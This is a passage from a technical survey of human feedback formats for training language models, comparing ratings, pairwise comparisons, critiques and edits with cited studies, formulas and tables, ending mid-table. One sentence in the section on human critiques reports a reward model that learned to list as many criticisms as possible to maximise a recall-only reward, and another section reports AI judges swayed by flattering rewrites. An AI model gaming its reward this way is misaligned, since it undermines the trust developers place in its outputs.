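The width of the region may also depend on how closely the test resembles the training data. Wang and colleagues tested models only on the kind of problem used in training. In *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divided eight passes through a dataset between SFT and reinforcement learning, then tested the models on familiar and unfamiliar biological problems. In one task, the models had to work out how a genetic variant leads to disease. On molecular pathways absent from training, one to three passes of SFT followed by reinforcement learning gave the best accuracy, about 78%. After SFT alone, a Qwen model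 reached about 71% and a Gemma model about 68%, although both models did well on familiar pathways.

A 10% tolerance would put the threshold for unfamiliar pathways at about 70%, so SFT alone would just pass with Qwen and fail with Gemma. With a 5% tolerance, it would fail with both. These budgets count training passes, and a pass of reinforcement learning takes more computing than one of SFT, so the figures can't be converted directly into numbers of labels. They still suggest that a team should include unfamiliar problems in its tests before relying on a wide near-optimal region.

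## Ratings or comparisons

A team that has decided how much to spend on demonstrations still has to choose between ratings and comparisons for the rest of its feedback. A rating on a five-point scale can carry up to $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ bits of information, while a comparison carries at most one bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question. But ratings require annotators to use the scale consistently. An annotator who gives an answer 2 out of 5 in the morning might give it 3 after an afternoon of worse ones, and a colleague might never go below 3. In a comparison, the same annotator judges both answers at the same time and by the same standard.

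Two ratings also give a comparison, since they show which answer scored higher. Ratings would therefore be the better format if people compared two answers by privately scoring each one and subtracting. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested whether people do this in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, and worked out how much noise each format can tolerate.

### A noisy score and a noisy choice

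Suppose there are $d$ answers with true scores $w_1, \dots, w_d$. A rating of answer $j$ is its true score plus random noise, and a comparison is the sign of a noisy difference:

$$y = w_j + \epsilon_c, \qquad\qquad y = \text{sign}(w_j - w_k + \epsilon_o).$$

The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma_c$ for ratings and $\sigma_o$ for comparisons. The model for comparisons is the Thurstone model, which is closely related to Bradley-Terry.

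Shah and colleagues evaluate each format by its minimax error, which is the expected squared error of the best possible estimation method on the true scores that are hardest for it. With $n$ labels spread evenly over the answers or pairs, the error per answer is

$$E_{\text{rating}} = \frac{d\,\sigma_c^2}{n}, \qquad 0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n} \;\le\; E_{\text{comparison}} \;\le\; \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n}.$$

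Here $\kappa = \Phi(2B/\sigma_o)\,[1-\Phi(2B/\sigma_o)]$, where $B$ is the largest absolute value a true score can have and $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

Both errors shrink in proportion to $d/n$. In the two-term model, both formats have a floor of zero and differ only in $a$, so their curves never cross. Which format is better depends on the noise, not on the budget.

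The bounds are too loose to show how noisy ratings must be before comparisons become the better choice. If $B$ and $\sigma_o$ are both 1, ratings must be about 100 times as noisy as comparisons before the bounds guarantee that comparisons are better, and their noise must be below 0.4% of the noise in comparisons before the bounds guarantee that ratings are better. Almost any real case falls between these two thresholds.

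### A worked example

A rough calculation gives a more useful threshold when the true scores are close together relative to the noise. A comparison then reveals as much about the difference between two answers as a numerical measurement of it with $\pi/2$ times the variance. Each answer appears in $2n/d$ comparisons, and with many different opponents, the errors in the opponents' scores mostly average out. The squared error per answer is therefore about

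$$\frac{(\pi/2)\,\sigma_o^2}{2n/d} = \frac{\pi}{4}\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n} \approx 0.79\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n}.$$

For the same number of labels, comparisons are better than ratings if $\sigma_o$ is less than about 1.13 times $\sigma_c$. If people compared two answers by privately scoring each and subtracting, $\sigma_o$ would be 1.41 times $\sigma_c$, and ratings would be better. Comparisons are therefore better only if comparing answers directly removes some of that noise.

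It can do so by cancelling out differences in strictness. Suppose a rating has a noise variance of 1.5, of which 1.0 comes from how strict the annotator happens to be and 0.5 from judging the particular answer. Strictness affects both answers in a comparison equally, so only the other part remains, once for each answer, and $\sigma_o^2$ is 1. For 100 answers, the typical errors are:

| Labels | Ratings | Comparisons |
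|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.122 | 0.089 |
| 40,000 | 0.061 | 0.044 |

At either budget, ratings need 1.9 times as many labels to match comparisons. If a comparison cost twice as much as a rating because the annotator had to read two answers, ratings would be slightly more cost-effective at every budget. Ratings would also be better if each annotator rated enough answers for the team to estimate and subtract that person's strictness, which would reduce the noise variance of a rating to about 0.5.

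Comparisons are less informative when the answers differ greatly in quality. If the gap between two answers is twice $\sigma_o$, nearly everyone picks the same one, and the comparison gives about a fifth as much information about the size of the gap as it would if the answers were equally good.

### Sample size and the choice of pairs

The theorem requires a fairly large sample. In the version in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015), the number of labels $n$ must be a multiple of $d(d-1)$ times a whole number that depends on the noise, where $d$ is the number of answers. For 100 answers, that means at least 9,900 labels, or two comparisons of every pair. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a different ranking on small budgets.

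A team can compare far fewer pairs if it chooses them well. Total squared error grows as $d^2/n$ when every pair is compared, and also when the pairs form an expander, a sparse but well-connected network in which each answer has only a few partners. With four partners each, 100 answers need about 400 comparisons, while covering every pair once takes 4,950. The error grows at least as fast as $d^3/n$ for poor designs, such as a chain in which each answer is compared only with its neighbours, or two separate groups joined by a single pair. In a chain, the estimated gap between the first and last of 100 answers is the sum of 99 smaller estimates, so their errors accumulate. When Shah and colleagues tried five designs with 140 crowd workers on each of three tasks, comparing every pair generally worked best and the chain worst.

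This theory requires a path of comparisons connecting every answer to every other, but comparisons for language models usually don't meet that condition. Most are between answers to the same prompt, so the data consist of many small, separate groups. A reward model can still connect these groups because it scores answers to every prompt with the same parameters. But *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) found that comparisons across prompts gave better reward models than comparisons within a prompt, and significantly better ones when the answers to each prompt were too alike. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) also reports that choosing pairs more carefully improves the data when the annotation budget is tight. Ratings avoid the problem of separate groups, provided that a 4 means the same thing for every prompt.

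### Seven crowdsourcing tasks

Shah and colleagues measured the noise in each format by giving seven tasks to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with 100 workers per task. They randomly assigned each worker to enter numbers or compare pairs. They then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted how often each group put a pair in the wrong order. Taglines and search results had no correct order, so the figures for those two tasks are the share of verdicts that disagreed with one another. The times are medians for the whole task.

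| Task | Error, compared directly | Error, from ratings | Time to compare | Time to rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
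| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Direct comparisons had the lower error in six of the seven tasks. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) later tested six of these tasks and found that direct comparisons and ratings converted to comparisons followed different distributions (p = 0.003). People evidently don't compare two items by scoring each and subtracting, so it doesn't follow that ratings contain at least as much information as comparisons.

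The apparent saving in time is less convincing, because comparisons were quicker per item but not per label. The six tasks had 74 items between them, and Rastogi and colleagues count 3,688 comparisons in total, including those derived from ratings, which is almost exactly one for every two items a worker saw. The workers who compared pairs therefore gave about half as many answers as those who rated, and each answer took 0.9 to 1.5 times as long as a rating.

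For three of the tasks, Shah and colleagues also estimated the true values from the answers of five randomly chosen workers per format, and repeated this 100 times. For city distances, comparisons roughly halved the squared error, from 0.330 with ratings to 0.168. For piano notes, they reduced it from 0.508 to 0.444. For spelling mistakes, where the noise in the two formats was most similar, there was no real difference. Comparisons gave a more accurate ranking in all three tasks. The better format can therefore depend on whether a team needs accurate scores or only a ranking.

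They advise first measuring the noise in both formats on a few items with known answers. For ratings, the noise is the standard deviation of the errors. For comparisons, it is calculated from how often annotators misjudge a known gap. If they get a one-point gap wrong 20% of the time, the Thurstone model implies $\sigma_o = 1/\Phi^{-1}(0.8) \approx 1.19$. If ratings of the same items have a standard deviation of 1.2, the ratio of comparison noise to rating noise is 0.99, which is below 1.13, so comparisons are slightly better per label. An error rate of 25% would raise $\sigma_o$ to 1.48 and favour ratings, so a pilot has to be large enough to tell 20% from 25%.

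### Rating and comparing the same model answers

Chat answers have no known true score, so researchers have mostly checked whether the two formats agree. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had one group of people rate answers by Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, from 1 to 7. A second group compared the same answers in 500 pairs, with ties allowed. The ratings and comparisons disagreed on about 59% of the pairs.

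Most of that disagreement came from ties. On 45% of the pairs, one format gave a tie and the other a winner, while the two gave opposite winners on only 14%. Ordinary disagreement between people may also explain much of it. Bansal and colleagues checked a fourth annotator's comparisons against the majority of three others, giving half a point when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Scored the same way, agreement between the two formats is 63%.

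The choice of format also affected how good the trained models appeared. Bansal and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to produce 24,600 ratings for $150 and 46,500 comparisons for $600, and trained a reward model on each set. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 Alpaca answers to new prompts. The table shows how many percentage points this added to Alpaca's win rate against a stronger model, as judged by people:

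| Reward model trained on | People compared the answers | People rated the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| Comparisons | 11.2 | 4.3 |

Comparisons looked twice as good as ratings when the models were tested by comparison, but they had no advantage when the models were tested by rating. The comparison set was also larger and cost four times as much, so the experiment can't show which format works better for the same money.

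*HelpSteer2-Preference* gives a fairer test because its dataset has both human ratings and human comparisons for each pair of answers. Three to five annotators rated both answers to a prompt, then chose the better one and recorded whether it was slightly better, better or much better. In 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, annotators still consistently preferred one answer. Comparisons can therefore pick up differences too small to show on a five-point scale.

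That extra detail didn't produce a better reward model. The table shows the RewardBench accuracy of reward models trained from Llama 3.1 70B. RewardBench tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher.

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
| Comparisons, winner only | 91.5% |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength of preference | 92.7% |
| Ratings first, then weighted comparisons | 93.7% |

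Ratings and weighted comparisons performed about equally well, and using both was slightly better than using either alone. Including the strength of each preference closed much of the gap between plain comparisons and ratings, which suggests that plain comparisons did worse because they discard information about the size of a difference. Comparisons also wasted more data. The researchers dropped about 30% of the pairs because annotators disagreed too much or showed no overall preference. They had first tried deriving comparisons from the existing ratings, but models trained on those comparisons were comparatively poor. The annotators rated both answers immediately before comparing them, so the two kinds of label are less independent than if separate groups had provided them.

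### Distracting features

Random noise averages out as labels accumulate, but a bias that most annotators share does not. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested for such a bias in four language models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, acting as judges. They took pairs of chat answers, found which one the judge liked less, and had another model rewrite it to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering without changing the facts. The judge then evaluated the pair again. Its preference flipped in about 35% of cases when it compared the answers directly, but in only 9% when it scored each one separately on a scale of 1 to 7.

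A flip isn't necessarily a mistake, since some users do prefer a confident tone. A second experiment had a clearer standard, because the judges had to assess only whether answers followed formatting instructions. In some pairs, a program had already verified that both answers followed all of them. When the judges scored these answers separately, they gave both the same score in 85 to 93% of pairs. When they compared the answers directly, they called a tie only 2 to 7% of the time, although the prompt offered that option. When one answer broke an instruction but sounded more assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, while the accuracy of scores barely changed.

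Shah and colleagues found the opposite for crowd workers, who were usually more accurate when comparing. The tasks may explain the difference. Judging which of two circles is larger involves few distractions, but two equally correct chat answers differ mainly in style, so a forced choice between them depends on style. Tripathi and colleagues tested no human annotators, so their percentages apply only to machine-made labels.

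### Ratings for simulated robots

Ratings have also done well in recent work on agents. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) proposes R4, a method that uses only the order of the rating classes. R4 takes one trajectory from each class, predicts the total reward of each, ranks them by that prediction, and penalises the mean squared difference between rank and rating. If three trajectories have ratings of 1, 2 and 0 but predicted ranks of 0, 2 and 1, the loss is $(1+0+1)/3 \approx 0.67$. An annotator has to keep the classes in order but doesn't have to keep the steps between them equal.

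On six simulated robot tasks, Kharyal and colleagues compared R4, which learns from ratings, with three methods that learn from comparisons, giving each method the same number of labels. R4 learned significantly faster than all three on three tasks and reached a significantly higher final reward on four. The ratings also took less viewing time, because an annotator watches one trajectory for a rating and two for a comparison.

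However, the labels in these runs came from the simulator's true reward, so the ratings had none of the inconsistency that is the main argument against them. R4 also chose its trajectories and timed its requests for feedback differently from the other methods. In a separate study, eight people rated trajectories and found it easy, but that study compared R4 only with an older rating method. The participants used from 4 to 12 rating classes and often gave different ratings to trajectories with similar rewards. R4 still performed almost as well as with simulated ratings.

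### Finer scales and small groups

If a team chooses ratings, it must also choose how many points the scale has. In *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) show that the value of a finer scale depends on how the team combines the answers. They asked 39 people in Thailand 1,020 questions about social attitudes, each on an 11-point scale. They used the answers of up to 20 of these people to predict the distribution of the other 19 people's answers. They made these predictions with two methods, one close to a simple average and the other a small neural network trained on earlier questions.

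On an 11-point scale, the network needed about 54% fewer people than averaging did to predict equally well. On a five-point scale it needed about 44% fewer, and with yes-or-no answers it needed almost as many. Averaging treats each answer only as above or below some level, which loses information about who gave it. A low score from a usually harsh person means something different from a low score from a generous one, and the network can learn this. Kagrecha and colleagues created the coarser scales by merging points on the 11-point scale, so they didn't test whether people answer differently when offered fewer options.

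They expect similar savings in training language models, where developers often reduce graded comparisons to a win or loss. When they changed the prediction task to resemble reward modelling, the network needed 29% fewer people on a five-point scale. In their example, 20 people each label 10,000 items, which makes 200,000 labels. With the network, 14 people are enough, but another 20 people must each label 1,000 of the items to train it. The total is then 160,000 labels, or 20% fewer.

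The benefit depends on the budget, because the network needs the same 20,000 training labels however many items there are. Most preference datasets have far fewer than 20 labels per item. With five people per item, simple averaging would need 50,000 labels for 10,000 items. If the 29% saving still applied, the network would need 35,500 labels plus the 20,000 for training, or 55,500 in total. For 100,000 items, it would need 375,000 labels instead of 500,000. This example compares two ways of combining labels, not ratings with comparisons.

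### Whether the budget can reverse the ranking

The better choice between ratings and comparisons could reverse as the budget grows only if the two had different error floors, and the model by Shah and colleagues has none. There is some evidence that comparisons have a floor. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models annotators who give each comparison only limited attention, and shows that more data can't repair the resulting distortion. Comparisons alone can't generally separate what people value from what they happened to notice or choose by default. Votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two AI models, also contain more cycles (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A) than chance would produce, and no set of scores can reproduce a cycle.

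Ratings must have a floor too, since annotators who score answers one at a time can share a bias toward confident ones. Nobody has measured which floor is higher for human labels. If comparisons had less noise but a higher floor, ratings would be better with enough labels. With invented values of $a = 15$ and $b = 0.08$ for comparisons and $a = 30$ and $b = 0.05$ for ratings, ratings would be better above 500 labels if both kinds of label cost the same.

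Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, study a related problem in which two AI models each guess the correct label for an item, and a person either finds the true label or, for less money, says which guess is closer. They prove that without some true labels, the final estimate will keep some error however much data the team buys, so the best plan always includes them. Comparisons are worth adding only if they provide enough information for their price. But the result doesn't show that ratings would remove this error, because a verified true label is far more reliable than an ordinary rating.

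None of these studies shows that the budget changes which format is better. Shah and colleagues predict that it doesn't once the sample is large enough, and the experiments on language models and robots mostly compare the formats at a single budget. For now, a team has better reason to choose a format based on noise, bias and price. Testing whether the budget matters would be fairly cheap, because the *HelpSteer2-Preference* data are public and already contain both kinds of label. Someone could train reward models on 5%, 20% and 100% of the pairs in each format and check whether the same format is better at each size.

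## Written critiques and edits

A rating or comparison doesn't include the reason for the annotator's judgment. An annotator who gives the answer about stale bread 2 out of 5 may object to its chemistry, its brevity or its lack of storage advice, and a reward model needs many more labels to learn which. Annotators state the objection in a critique and fix the problem in an edit, so both should teach the model more per label than a rating or comparison, at least while labels are scarce. Much of the evidence comes from critiques written by language models, and little of it compares critiques or edits with other feedback at several budgets.

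### Three uses for a critique

A developer can give the critique to a reward model as extra input. Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, attach a critique to each answer in a comparison and train with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w,c_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l,c_l) - m\big)\big].$$

Here $c_w$ and $c_l$ are the critiques of the winner and the loser, and the margin $m$ is larger when the annotator strongly preferred the winner. A reward model trained this way needs a critique of every answer it scores later. Reinforcement learning can involve hundreds of thousands of answers, so a language model has to write those critiques.

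Human critiques can also be used to train a model to write critiques. The simplest method is SFT on the human critiques. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when its critique makes the same main points as a person's.

The third use is to guide a revision, which then serves as a demonstration or as the winner in a comparison.

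### Machine critiques and 5,000 comparisons

Ye and colleagues started with 5,000 human comparisons of chatbot answers and had six language models criticise both answers in each pair. They then trained reward models with and without the critiques and measured accuracy on RewardBench. For a reward model built on a 35-billion-parameter base model, the table shows how many comparisons without critiques it took to match the accuracy achieved with 5,000 that had them.

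| Model that wrote the critiques | Comparisons needed without critiques |
|---|---|
| Command R or Llama 2 70B | about 62,000 |
| Command R+ | about 90,000 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | more than 200,000 |

Ye and colleagues also trained on 50,000, 100,000 and 200,000 comparisons, with and without critiques by Command R+. The critiques' advantage shrank as the data grew and had nearly disappeared at 200,000. In the two-term model, these critiques lower $a$ but barely change the floor, so their advantage fades without reversing. Ye and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo's critiques only with the 5,000 comparisons, so it is unknown whether their advantage would also fade.

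The estimate that one good critique is worth about 40 comparisons appears to come from dividing 200,000 comparisons by 5,000. But each of those 5,000 comparisons had two critiques, so the figure per critique is closer to 20. With Command R+, 10,000 critiques replaced about 85,000 comparisons, or about 8.5 per critique.

The savings may also depend on a weak starting point. With 5,000 comparisons and no critiques, the reward model was right on only 25% of ordinary chat questions, where guessing would give 50%. With more data, its accuracy on those questions reached 91%. Ye and colleagues also tried starting from Command R, which had already been trained on a large amount of preference data. Critiques from five of the six models lowered its average accuracy over RewardBench's four categories, and GPT-4 Turbo's raised it by about one point.

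Ye and colleagues tested whether stronger critics helped only by passing on their own verdicts. They asked Command R+ to score the answers directly. Reward models that read its critiques did better than those direct scores on reasoning and on trick questions, so the benefit did not come only from copying its verdicts. The researchers did not use any of the reward models to train a language model.

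### Correcting a model's guesses about a person

A similar early lead appears when people correct what a model has inferred about them. In *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026), 450 people made 20 choices each about moral dilemmas, and 449 others did the same with pairs of films. After each choice, some participants saw three statements about what they seemed to prefer, such as a liking for emotional depth. One group could keep or remove each statement, while another could move it along a five-level scale from "skip" to "love". This was a limited kind of language feedback because participants clicked instead of writing.

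The system represents a person's preferences by ten weights, $\theta$, and finds them by minimising

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(\text{choice}_t \mid \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta - \bar\theta\rVert^2.$$

The corrections determine $\bar\theta$, and $\mu$ sets how strongly they influence the estimate. Each new choice adds a term to the sum while $\mu$ stays the same, so the corrections have less influence as choices accumulate. The measured curves followed this pattern. Predictions that used the corrections started well ahead of those based on choices alone, and the two converged as the number of choices grew.

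Some of that convergence may be due to a poor setting of $\mu$. The curves used a value chosen before the experiment, which turned out to be too high. With better values, the corrections still improved accuracy in three of the four groups when the model had nearly all 20 choices:

| Task | Keep or remove | Five-level scale |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | +4.5 points | +2.3 points |
| Films | −0.7 points | +2.6 points |

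The small loss on films could easily be due to chance. The participants in that group clearly preferred the profile that used their corrections, even though it predicted their choices no better. A team that judges this kind of feedback by user satisfaction could therefore pay for corrections that don't improve the model.

Prior knowledge of what people care about improved accuracy more than asking each person to correct the model. Before the experiment, a language model identified ten features that plausibly matter in each domain, such as humour in films or privacy in dilemmas. Restricting the preference model to these features instead of ten random ones raised accuracy by 8.1 points on dilemmas and 6.8 on films.

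### Human critiques for reward models

Wang and colleagues used human critiques to train generative reward models, which write a critique of two answers before choosing the better one. Training usually rewards such a model whenever it picks the right answer. With only two answers, the model can often pick the right one for a bad reason, and rewarding only its choice would reinforce the flawed critique. When Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the right answer, its critique was flawed 26% of the time, compared with 44% for one 7-billion-parameter reward model.

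Their method gives 0 for a wrong verdict, 1 for a right one, and a bonus if the critique also matches a person's. GPT-5 mini extracts the main points from both critiques and calculates an F1 score, which is high only if the model makes most of the person's points and few others. The bonus requires a score above 0.5. An earlier score measured only the share of the person's points that the model covered, which led the model to list as many criticisms as possible.

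Human critiques accompanied 36,255 (22%) of the 164,062 comparisons in the training data. A second model predicted the bonus for the other 127,807. It learned from the comparisons with critiques and kept updating as the reward model changed.

For a 7-billion-parameter model, the bonus improved accuracy on all seven benchmarks, raising the average from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper gives the second average as 64.8%, which doesn't match the seven scores it lists.) Wang and colleagues also trained a language model using reward models trained with and without the bonus. On average across four AI judges, answers from the version that used the reward model with the bonus won 52% of comparisons and lost 39%.

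In a smaller experiment, Wang and colleagues tested how many critiques this takes by using only the HelpSteer3 data and hiding the critiques for a random half of it. With predicted bonuses for that half, about 18,000 human critiques worked as well as 36,000. Without predicted bonuses, critiques on half the data were worse than no critiques, probably because equally good critiques then earned different rewards. Wang and colleagues caution that the saving may not carry over to data unlike the training set. The number of comparisons stayed fixed, so the experiment doesn't show whether the money for 18,000 critiques would have been better spent on more comparisons.

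### When a critique can save exponentially many attempts

In theory, the savings from critiques can be far larger. In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025) consider a learner that must find one correct solution with $L$ steps and $|S|$ options at each step. The table shows how the difficulty grows with each kind of feedback in their analysis. It also gives the most attempts a methodical learner would need for six steps with ten options each.

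| Feedback after a wrong attempt | Growth in difficulty | Most attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| "Wrong" | $\lvert S\rvert^L$ | 1,000,000 |
| The position of the first wrong step | $\lvert S\rvert L$ | 55 |
| The position and the correct step | $L$ | 7 |
| The full solution | constant | 2 |

In a task with six steps and ten options per step, a learner told only that its answer is wrong may have to try every combination. If it is also told where the first mistake is, it can work out one step at a time, with at most nine wrong guesses per step. If it is also given the correct option for that step, it doesn't have to guess, and six corrections are enough.

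The exponential saving is relative to a pass-or-fail verdict on the whole solution. In the table, critiques have no advantage over demonstrations, since one full solution is enough to solve the problem. Critiques could still be better value if they are much cheaper to write. In the example, up to six corrections would have to cost less than one full solution.

Xu and colleagues measure difficulty by the *transfer eluder dimension*, $d$. This is roughly the length of the longest series of attempts in which each could still earn a reward that the feedback on earlier attempts left uncertain. Their algorithm discards explanations that conflict with the feedback and tries the most promising of those left. After $T$ attempts, its total loss of reward compared with always choosing the best action is at most of order

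$$T^{3/4}\,(\log N)^{1/4}\,\sqrt{d},$$

ignoring some logarithmic factors, where $N$ measures how many distinct explanations there are.

The guarantee depends on three assumptions. First, the learner's possible explanations must include the true one, and the learner must know how much reward any action would earn under each. Second, the learner must be able to tell whether an explanation is consistent with a critique. Third, the critiques must be unbiased, which means that on average no explanation fits them better than the true one. If most annotators wrongly believed that dry air makes bread stale, their critiques would be biased, and more of them would make the learner more confident in the wrong explanation.

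Real language models also don't search blindly through a million combinations, so a critique saves them less. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, measured how much critiques help a model that has stopped improving. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with rewards for correct answers. Its performance levelled off after about 120 training steps, and increasing the number of problems from 4,000 to 32,000 made little difference. It still failed 29% of the training problems on all four attempts. They then asked it to revise its failed solutions after different kinds of feedback:

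| Feedback on the failed solution | Problems then solved |
|---|---|
| "Incorrect" | 7.1% |
| "Incorrect", with the right final answer | 6.9% |
| A step-by-step critique by a language model | 55.4% |

The final answer alone didn't help, so the benefit came from comments on the reasoning steps. A critic that can solve the problem may also reveal part of the solution. When Zhang and colleagues added revised solutions to the training of a newer model, Qwen3-8B, its average score on eight benchmarks was about 4.5 points higher than with numerical rewards alone.

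Critiques seem to lower the error floor in Zhang and colleagues' study, unlike in Ye and colleagues'. Training on more problems with the same numerical reward had stopped helping, but critiques let the model solve some of the problems it had been failing. However, neither study used human critiques, and Zhang and colleagues counted training problems, not the cost of writing critiques.

### What one edit contains

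An edit provides several labels. The edited answer is a demonstration, and pairing it with the original gives a comparison. The changes also show where the fault was and how much work the answer needed. In the bread example, the annotator changed "The cold air in a fridge dries the bread out, so it goes stale" to "The starch in bread recrystallises faster in the cold, so it goes stale." The annotator kept the ending, so the fault was in the stated cause. Turning the old sentence into the new one takes eight word insertions, deletions or substitutions. Dividing eight by the original's 14 words gives an edit cost of 0.57.

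These four labels all come from the same judgment, so they are less informative than four independent ones, and each has a weakness. The edited answer leaves out where to keep the loaf, which a demonstration written from scratch included. The comparison doesn't show how either version ranks against a different answer, and corrections of an agent's trajectory have the same limit. Annotators may change words that were not at fault. The amount of editing can also be misleading, since inserting the single word "not" can reverse the meaning of a paragraph.

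### Edits as demonstrations and as comparisons

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) analyses training a language model on the edits that users make to a writing assistant's drafts. It compares SFT on the edited text, DPO on pairs of edited and original text, and reinforcement learning against a model that predicts the edit cost.

SFT has an error floor because users often stop before a draft is ideal. Suppose that a user turns any given draft into the ideal answer with probability at least $\gamma$. Misra and colleagues prove that

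$$\lVert \text{edited} - \text{ideal} \rVert \;\le\; (1-\gamma)\,\lVert \text{draft} - \text{ideal} \rVert,$$

where each term is the distance between two probability distributions over answers. If $\gamma$ is 0.8, editing removes at least 80% of the distance. If it is 0.1, as much as 90% can remain. A model that imitates the edited texts perfectly keeps whatever distance is left, however many edits it trains on.

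DPO can avoid this floor because it learns the direction of the change, so even an edit that only slightly improves a poor draft is evidence about what the user wants. The proof assumes that edit frequencies are exactly proportional to the ideal model's probabilities. For example, if the ideal model is twice as likely to give answer B as answer A, users must edit A into B twice as often as they edit B into A. The proof also requires the drafts and edits to cover the kinds of answer that the trained model might give, and DPO needs more edits when this coverage is poorer.

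Together, these results suggest a crossover. In both bounds, the part of the error that shrinks does so in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. If actual errors followed the bounds, SFT would have an error of $b + a_1/\sqrt{n}$ and DPO an error of $a_2/\sqrt{n}$, and DPO would become better at

$$n^* = \left(\frac{a_2 - a_1}{b}\right)^2.$$

With invented values of $a_1 = 1$, $a_2 = 4$ and $b = 0.1$, the crossover comes at 900 edits. If users made less complete edits and $b$ rose to 0.3, it would come at 100. Both training methods can use the same edits, so a team that reached the crossover would switch methods without changing what data it buys.

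Misra and colleagues tested all the methods except reinforcement learning on 20,000 summaries and 10,000 emails. A language model played the user. A "strong" user edited each draft to satisfy every preference on a hidden list, and a "weak" user addressed only some of them. The table gives the average edit cost (lower is better) on 200 new tasks, all with a strong user.

| Training | Summaries, strong editor | Summaries, weak editor | Emails, strong editor | Emails, weak editor |
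|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| SFT and DPO losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

As predicted, SFT did worse when the edits came from weak users, especially on summaries, where it lost nearly all its benefit. DPO did no worse with weak users, but DPO on strong users' edits of summaries did worse than no training. Models trained with DPO tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit, and Misra and colleagues had to trim the repetition before scoring. DPO's poor result may therefore be due to unstable training rather than a lack of information in the edits.

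Combining the two losses gave by far the best summaries but didn't help with emails. Misra and colleagues also tried keeping all the trained models and using the edit cost of each new task to choose the next model. This method was never the best, but its largest shortfall from the best result was about as small as the combined loss's.

The experiment used only one number of edits per task, so it doesn't show whether SFT leads on smaller datasets. None of the studies here varies the number of edits while comparing edits with another kind of feedback, so the predicted crossover remains untested. Real users may also edit less thoroughly than even the weak simulated user, who always made some of the requested changes.

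### Collecting critiques and edits together

Annotators can write a critique of an answer and then edit the answer to match it. Jin, Mehri and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models with Human Feedback Through Natural Language*, collected 1,000 such examples and trained models on them in three formats. One format used only the revised answer, as in ordinary SFT on demonstrations. Another also included the original draft, and the third included both the draft and the critique. People and GPT-4 compared the models' answers to 486 prompts.

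| Training format | Compared with | Win rate, people | Win rate, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft and revision | Revision only | 58.5% | 68.8% |
| Draft, critique and revision | Revision only | 64.0% | 70.0% |
| Draft, critique and revision | Draft and revision | 54.0% | 56.9% |

Most of the gain came from including the draft, which requires no extra writing by the annotator. Adding the critique helped less, and with so few prompts a 54% win rate could be partly luck. Models trained on drafts also write a draft before their final answer, so some of their advantage may come from having two tries.

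Unusually, Jin and colleagues varied the number of examples, from 200 to 1,000 in steps of 200. Revisions improved considerably up to 600 examples, then levelled off from about 800. With 800 examples, a 6-billion-parameter model's revisions beat its original answers 65% of the time, compared with 82% for a 40-billion-parameter model. Jin and colleagues conclude that models learn more easily from critiques than from comparisons, but they trained no model on comparisons, so the experiment can't support that conclusion.

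The models were much better at following critiques than at writing them. On answers with known errors, ChatGPT scored the 40-billion-parameter model's critiques at 3.2 out of 5 for identifying the problem. When the model received a correct critique, its revisions scored 4.9. This suggests that a team short of money should pay people for critiques and let the model make the edits.

Results from *HelpSteer3*, a much larger dataset, are less clear. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA collected human critiques of 81,642 answers and kept up to three per answer. A separate group of annotators used the critiques to edit 14,461 answers. The researchers trained a critic and an editor on these data, then tested them on answers from an existing 70-billion-parameter model. The table gives scores on Arena Hard, a set of difficult prompts.

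| Critic | Editor | Arena Hard score |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 85.0 |
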